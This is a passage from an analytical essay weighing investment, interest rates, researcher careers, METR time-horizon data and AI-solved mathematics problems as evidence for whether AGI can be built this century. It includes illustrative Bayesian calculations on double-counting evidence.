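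If the first two investors both invest, the third should too, even if her own research is unfavourable. Her research only cancels out the first investor's, and the second investor's choice still counts slightly in favour. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their research no longer affects what they do. If the technology is bad, the chance that the first two both invest is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, and the chance that both decline is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Otherwise one invests and the other declines, and the next pair starts again. The crowd therefore backs a bad technology 28 ÷ (28 + 48), or 37%, of the time. A single investor would be wrong 40% of the time, so even a thousand investors are only slightly more reliable than one.

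But such a cascade is fragile. Followers know how little research lies behind it, so even minor public news can reverse it. AI investors constantly get news about companies' revenues and new models. Copying therefore explains a sudden rush into AI better than it explains several years of growing investment.

Finally, the people who decide on the spending often risk other people's money. The manager of a venture capital fund typically takes a fifth of any profit and bears little of any loss, which makes long shots attractive. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls most of the votes. In September 2025 he said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. His fortune depends on Meta's shares, so he has a lot to lose, but other shareholders would bear most of the loss.

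Shareholders have begun to object. Love and Soper report that Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount in late October 2026, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value, after the company kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion this year. The companies are also borrowing more. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports one analyst's projection that the four largest will spend about $600 billion more through 2028 than their businesses generate. Borrowed money is especially weak evidence about AGI because lenders need to believe only that the borrower will repay, and they earn the same interest whether or not AGI arrives.

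### Bubbles around technologies that work

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s suggests that a crash in AI investment would not prove the technology was never real, though many people would probably take it as proof. Steam trains had been carrying passengers between Liverpool and Manchester since 1830, before investors rushed into railways. Parliament passed 263 railway acts in 1846 alone. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, and by 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value, but the trains worked throughout.

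In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The claim seems to have begun at the carrier WorldCom, and a government report repeated it in 1998. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but not enough to support so many networks. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026), the financial historian John Turner calls such an episode a "useful bubble", because investors lose money but society keeps the infrastructure.

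Forecasters disagree about whether the AI boom is a bubble. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel in late 2025, some members attributed the construction of data centres to a bubble, while others expected revenue from AI agents to pay for it. The median expert predicted that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Jessica Wachter, one of the two economists behind the productivity calculation, told Mint that the risk is about the same as in ordinary stock market investment, because the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic show that people will pay for AI. But both companies have also raised large sums from investors who hope for AGI, and they may be spending some of that money on data centres. If so, demand for data centres depends partly on the bet on AGI.

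Railways and fibre already worked when their bubbles began. Chatbots and coding assistants already work too, but AGI is a further step that might or might not be possible. Investors have also backed technologies that did not work. Theranos raised more than $700 million for a machine that was supposed to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, and wealthy, well-advised people lost nearly everything they had put in. Neither a boom nor a crash is therefore strong evidence about whether a technology is feasible.

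### Why people become AI researchers

Choosing a career in AI is also a bet, but it rarely depends on AGI. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, which a person could accept without believing in AGI. Less famous researchers also earn more in AI than in most other sciences, and they can work on interesting problems, such as translation or predicting the shapes of proteins, that they may solve within a few years. So a doubling in the number of AI researchers might show only that pay had risen. Treating the money and the number of researchers as separate evidence would also be double counting, since the money funds the researchers' salaries.

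People show their beliefs more clearly when they give something up for them. Sutskever joined OpenAI at its start in 2015 despite offers several times larger from elsewhere, although OpenAI still paid him $1.9 million in 2016. In 2024 another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned over safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. These choices are good evidence that both men meant what they said about advanced AI, but weaker evidence that they were right, because sincere people can be wrong and many others with similar knowledge made no such sacrifice.

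### What interest rates imply

Investors in AI companies are likely to be enthusiasts, but everyone who lends money for decades has a stake in how AI will affect the economy. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that lenders' expectations should affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expect to become much richer or to die have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest.

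The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction raises the rate in the same way as impatience. Chow and colleagues support the link with data on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They also use forecasts of inflation in 89 countries.

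Real interest rates are far below 31%. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin gives the American 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years but within the historical range. He concludes that investors do not confidently expect growth of around 30% soon, but adds that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

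A rough calculation shows how much confidence in transformative AI these rates can rule out. Suppose a bond's repayment would be worthless to the lender if transformative AI came first, because the lender would be dead or already very rich. If such AI has a probability q of arriving before the bond matures in T years, the yearly interest rate must rise by about −ln(1 − q) ÷ T to compensate the lender.

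| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the ten-year interest rate would rise by about seven percentage points, an obvious change. A 25% chance within thirty years would add only one point to the 30-year rate, and ordinary changes in monetary policy or government borrowing could hide that. So if the theory is right, current interest rates are good evidence that investors don't share the boldest forecasts from AI companies, but the rates are compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI by the 2050s.

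Investors could also be mistaken. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that investors were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

Other economists question whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a blog post, argues that growth can take different forms, and that if it brings valuable new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. A later post on the same blog, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In that model, the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, and people who buy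 safe bonds may become poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result from different assumptions. In that paper's model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines its share of the automated labour, so competition for wealth beforehand pushes rates up.

Chow and colleagues accept some of these complications in the latest version of their paper, from June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Chow and colleagues allow that greater uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes, and their appendix describes several other models in which faster growth need not raise rates. Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion from the spending figures. They expect long-term growth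 of about 7% a year but expect the safe interest rate to rise by only half a percentage point, because the growth is so uncertain.

Andrews and Farboodi also examined how yields on American government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should have risen if good news about AI raises interest rates. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

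The result is based on only thirty events, and removing some combinations of two or three dates makes it no longer statistically significant. If the result holds, it suggests that bond investors think AI matters to the whole economy, but it doesn't show what effect they expect. Yields might have fallen because investors expected slower growth or a smaller risk of catastrophe. They might equally have fallen because AI was making wealthy people richer, and wealthy people save more, or because faster growth would make government debt safer.

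Interest rates therefore provide some evidence against transformative AI within a few years, but very little evidence about whether AGI is achievable. AGI could arrive in 2060 and raise growth only to 5%, especially if it were expensive or governments restricted its use.

### Money as a cause of success

Investment can also help produce the technology investors are betting on. More money pays for more chips and experiments, so researchers can try in a year what might otherwise have taken ten. This is why Davidson counted years with more research as more trials. A prediction of AGI by 2035 could even fulfil itself by attracting the money that makes that date feasible.

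But money can only speed up something that is possible. No budget would have produced a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI is possible with methods people could discover this century, and a 50% chance that, if it is, they will build it by 2100. The chance of AGI this century is then 45%. If heavy investment leads her to raise the 50% to 70%, the chance of AGI this century rises to 63%, although she still gives a 90% chance that it is possible. To make this change, she only needs to believe that investors will keep spending, even if she doesn't trust their judgment.

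Heavy spending also makes failure more informative. AI researchers in the 1970s had slow computers and small budgets, so their failure to reach human-level intelligence was weak evidence of a deeper obstacle. If companies spend several trillion dollars by 2030 and their systems stop improving, it will be much harder to blame a lack of resources, and the case against current methods will be far stronger.

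## Do direct arguments and results make expert opinion redundant?

People ask experts about things they cannot check for themselves. An engineer's word that machines can fly is good evidence for someone who has never seen an aircraft, but it adds nothing once that person has watched one fly. Philosophers say that one piece of evidence "screens off" another when the second adds nothing for someone who already has the first.

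Goldman's formula for whether a second expert's opinion adds to the first's can also be used with results in place of the first expert. Given the results, it divides the probability that the expert would believe the claim if it were true by the probability that they would believe it if it were false. If the opinion depends only on the results, as a follower's depends only on the guru, this ratio is 1 and the opinion is redundant. If the expert also knows something else that bears on the claim, the ratio is above 1 and the opinion still adds evidence.

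A result makes expert opinion redundant only on the claim it settles. On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds and covered 37 metres. Nobody who saw it needed an expert to tell them that a powered machine could carry a person through the air. But a witness who wondered whether aircraft would ever cross the Atlantic should still have asked an engineer, who would have known how much lighter engines might become and how much fuel a wing could lift. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919.

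Computers have already written working programs and proved famous theorems, so nobody needs an expert's opinion on whether they can. Expert opinion is still useful on whether people can build AI that does nearly all intellectual work before 2100, because no one has yet shown that directly.

### The brain as a working example

The simplest argument that AGI is possible in principle is that general intelligence already exists. A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter, runs on roughly 20 watts, and evolved without a designer. So no law of nature rules out a physical system that does intellectual work at a human level, whereas the inventors of perpetual-motion machines had no existing example to show that theirs were possible.

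Anyone can follow the argument that AGI is possible because brains exist. Someone who has already considered it learns much less from expert belief that AGI is possible at all, and nothing from a researcher who believes it for that reason alone.

One objection is that the brain may do something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose argued this in 1989 from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human understanding cannot consist of following such rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent, and for complicated rules she may have no way of knowing. AI's recent proofs show that a machine can do much of a mathematician's work without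 whatever Penrose thinks computers lack. They do not refute him, because he never denied that a computer could find proofs by following rules.

Another objection is that people may be unable to copy the brain even if it is just a very complicated computer. By 1986 biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm, and decades later they still could not simulate everything it does. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and needs years of learning among other people to become capable. But engineers do not have to copy the brain to build advanced AI, just as they did not have to copy birds' flapping wings to build aircraft. Language models resemble brains only loosely.

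The brain is strong evidence that advanced AI is possible in principle, but it is little guide to when it will be built and no guide to how. The Sun is an equally good working example of fusion, but people have been trying to build a fusion power plant for seventy years.

### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible on a computer, even in principle. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, whose parts and rules change over time, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and which behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematicians can write equations that predict the motion of the planets for centuries, but they have no equations that good for a system like the brain, and Landgrebe and Smith think they never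 will. Since a computer can run only what someone can express in mathematics, they conclude that no computer will match human intelligence.

The premise about prediction is plausible, since nobody will ever write equations that predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. The weak step is assuming that a machine needs such equations to be intelligent. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day three months ahead, but their simulations still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine that does a lawyer's work must produce competent legal advice, but it need not predict what any actual lawyer would have written, which other lawyers cannot do either.

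In a book published a few months before ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. Present systems hold long conversations, explain jokes and draft contracts, and their makers never had a mathematical model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluent conversation is not mastery, but these abilities are still strong evidence against inferring that no machine can do the work because nobody can model the brain. Their argument keeps some force for work that goes on for months among people whose aims keep changing. A system trained on past examples is most likely to meet something new in such work, and the evidence about AI is thinnest there.

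### The proof that learning is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues make a more limited claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they do not dispute that human-like AI is possible in principle. They claim to prove that creating it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows too fast for anyone ever to supply it.

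Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has unlimited examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She has to find a program, below some fixed length, that chooses a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. They show that a fast method for doing this would also quickly solve a second problem, which is to decide whether a short program can predict a given set of examples perfectly or whether no short program can do much better than guessing. Computer scientists have proved that this second problem is at least as hard as thousands of others for which they have sought a fast method since the 1970s, and most believe that no such method exists.

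The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The theorem covers every possible pattern linking situations to behaviour, including patterns as hard to work out as a well-made code. Human behaviour has a particular structure, which a method might learn easily while failing on patterns that no person produces. Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof: someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and allow for the fact that each learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

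Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, because problems that are intractable in general are often manageable in practice. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. No known method is fast for every list, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

The proof is meant to count against current methods, which learn from data, and therefore against predictions that advanced AI will arrive soon. Success on tasks of a given size cannot refute it, because the theorem is about how fast the difficulty grows. But learning has already produced systems that do many hours of skilled work, so if there is such a limit, it lies well beyond the tasks people once expected to be out of reach. Much of the recent progress also came from training on problems with checkable answers, which does not require imitating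 people.

A reader who can follow the proof and the reply does not need to count how many computer scientists accept each. Most people cannot follow them, so expert opinion about these arguments is still useful to them.

### Time horizons in November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known direct measure of AI progress. In March 2025 the longest horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

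METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from that time. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the system succeeds half the time), and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 27 hours and, for simplicity, that s is 1. The system then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, 90% of the time on tasks of 3 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A system with a 27-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on tasks that take a person three or four working days.

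If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in the autumn of 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. These dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's growth rate, that error would shift the dates by only about four months. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not rule out and that might affect the growth rate itself.

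Critics object more to the choice of tasks than to the statistics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A computer could score all of them, none required dealing with other AI agents, and few punished mistakes or limited the resources a system could use. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no information about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, likewise contrasts self-contained benchmark tasks with workplace tasks, which often have no clear end or agreed right answer.

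AI companies' internal records provide a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse at real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

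Naam is right about the size of the gap. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four figures gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The same rough calculation has the horizon doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend, so the gap is indeed widening. But that is still very fast growth, so Witkin's conclusion looks too strong. The benchmark greatly exaggerates the length of real tasks AI can handle, but it is a fair guide to the direction of progress and a rough guide to its speed.

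### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because people chose the problems long before any AI system existed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any earlier year was four.

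Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples (single examples that break a rule) made up about a fifth of AI's results and about a quarter of those by people over the previous decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI solved most of the problems by trying examples very quickly, which a machine might do without much understanding.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives some idea of how often AI fails. The company set its agents 4,000 problems and published results on 372 (9%). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the agents fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. They therefore fully solved about 6% of all 4,000, a remarkably high rate for major open problems, and each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing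 maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems its agents could not solve. Data on those 3,600 failures would be very useful for judging what AI still lacks. If the failures were spread evenly across mathematics, more computing might be enough, but a cluster in problems that need a new theory would suggest a missing ability.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics comes to affect science and technology. Whether or not the results are useful, their difficulty makes them evidence about AGI.

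### Judgment, whole occupations and physical work

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train a system by rewarding correct answers. Much intellectual work is harder to check. A manager who chooses a strategy may not know for years whether it was a good one, and even then she can't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

METR's November update included some tasks of this type. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One organisation chose both tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score. Still, these results are the most direct evidence of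 a weakness in present systems that bears on the proposition, since nearly every profession depends on judgment.

Doing a whole job is also harder than succeeding at separate tasks. OpenAI's agents worked without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at each was independent, an agent would finish all three without help only about 7% of the time (0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25). A human researcher also has to notice when a task has gone wrong and decide what to do next. No result so far shows an AI system doing everything that a lawyer, an economist or a head teacher does over a year.

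Theorems and software tasks provide little evidence about physical work. The survey questions about HLMI and FAOL include physical work, but the proposition does not.

### Who can interpret the results?

People who have seen the same results often disagree about what they imply, so the results still need interpretation. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

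Fisher and Severini trace such disagreements more to beliefs about history and technological change than to technical knowledge. People who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think none of these questions has a scientifically proven answer, so people answer them partly from a general picture of how the world changes.

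Their best example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil thinks that technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks that all growth under competition follows an S-curve, which starts fast and levels off at a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart in advance. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

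growth rate = k × (1 − x ÷ L)

Here k is the initial growth rate, x is the present level, and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of k, and at 10% it is 90% of k. Measurements with ordinary errors would probably not reveal the slowdown until x was a substantial fraction of L. Someone who expects a ceiling also has to know where it is. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would settle at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

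METR's trend has the same problem. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is consistent both with exponential growth that continues past a working year and with a ceiling at a hundred hours. Choosing between them requires a view about what produces the growth and whether it will run out. AI researchers know a lot about this, but part of the answer depends on electricity, money and politics. Fisher and Severini also cite economists who find that research in many fields is getting harder, with its productivity halving about every 13 years.

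They conclude that the debate needs more philosophers, historians of technology and political theorists. This is reasonable for their question of whether AI will transform society. For the narrower question of whether people can build AGI, their case has weakened since they wrote in January 2025, because results have settled some questions that people used to answer from their general outlook. Before the autumn of 2026, for example, people's views on whether a machine could prove a great theorem depended partly on temperament. Historians and philosophers have also not shown that they forecast technology better than engineers.

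Both sides tend to overlook people who know the work itself. Mathematicians can best assess whether a proof is important, and METR's researchers could tell that the tests designed by AI were useless. An experienced judge or social worker knows which parts of the job never appear in a task description. If the remaining doubt is about whole occupations, the opinions of people who do the work about what an AI system still gets wrong may be worth more than another survey of computer scientists. But they are no better than anyone else at predicting how quickly those faults will disappear.

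### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Some results are not public, and for these expert judgment is clearly not redundant. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much the company's AI was speeding up its research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for about 80% of the increase.

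Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader with only the public version must therefore rely on METR's judgment, as Goldman's novice relies on an expert.

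After METR's assessment appeared, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. To the extent that they were only following METR, their new dates add no further evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the new dates are mostly better but complains that the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, on evidence that was already public.

### An illustrative calculation

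The same care is needed when combining what researchers say, how many of them there are and how much money investors have committed. This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much the answer depends on whether the three kinds of evidence are independent.

Suppose we start with even odds that, before 2100, people will build AI that does nearly all intellectual work. These odds have to include the direct arguments, such as the example of the brain, but not yet the opinions of experts. We therefore can't start with a base rate drawn from technologies that specialists thought feasible, because it would already include expert opinion. Suppose also that the surveys have a likelihood ratio of 4, the number of researchers a ratio of 3, and the money invested a ratio of 3. The last ratio is generous, since investment shows only that investors see at least a small chance of success. If the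 three were independent, the combined ratio would be 4 × 3 × 3, or 36, which would raise the even odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

Expert belief and investment are not independent of direct results. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping its line going up. What the latest models can do influences researchers' survey answers and students' career choices, and investors watch both the models and the researchers. People using surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all been watching the same systems improve, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that agreement between these methods is a stronger signal because the methods are independent.

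Experts' beliefs can also share an older source. Fisher and Severini suspect that early surveys reflected ideas that had circulated for decades among enthusiasts for a technological "singularity", a point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. They note that about 68% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run.

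Suppose that all three kinds of evidence mostly reflect the same visible results, and that their combined ratio is 5, only slightly more than for the surveys alone. The odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, so the chance that nobody builds such AI this century is 17% instead of 3%.

The right method is to start with the results and then multiply only by what people's beliefs add for someone who already knows those results. A person who has reached 83% from the beliefs of researchers, students and investors might instead read about the time horizons and the solved problems, give these a ratio of 5 too, and multiply again to reach 25 to 1, or 96%. She would be counting the results twice, because they were the reason those beliefs had a ratio of 5.

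| How the evidence is combined | Joint ratio | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, headcount and money, if independent | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 97% |
| The same three, if they mostly reflect shared results | 5 | 83% |
| Shared results counted again as a separate item (a mistake) | 5 × 5 = 25 | 96% |
| Results first, then what experts add to them | 5 × 1.2 = 6 | 86% |

The 1.2 in the last row stands for experts' private knowledge, such as what METR saw inside Anthropic, and their skill at telling superficial successes from deep ones. If experts had neither, it would be 1, and their opinions would add no evidence beyond the results. Someone who can examine the results closely might decide that 5 is too high or too low for them. She should then replace the 5 with her own figure instead of multiplying the two.

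Results that arrive after a forecast are new evidence, because the forecasters could not have taken them into account. LEAP's experts gave AGI this century an 80% chance in the spring of 2026, before the main run of mathematical proofs, which most of the experts had not expected so soon. Someone who starts from that 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, can add the proofs without double-counting. If the proofs were one and a half times as likely in a world where AGI arrives this century as in one where it does not, the odds would rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. LEAP's next forecast will already reflect the proofs, so anyone who uses it should not add them again.
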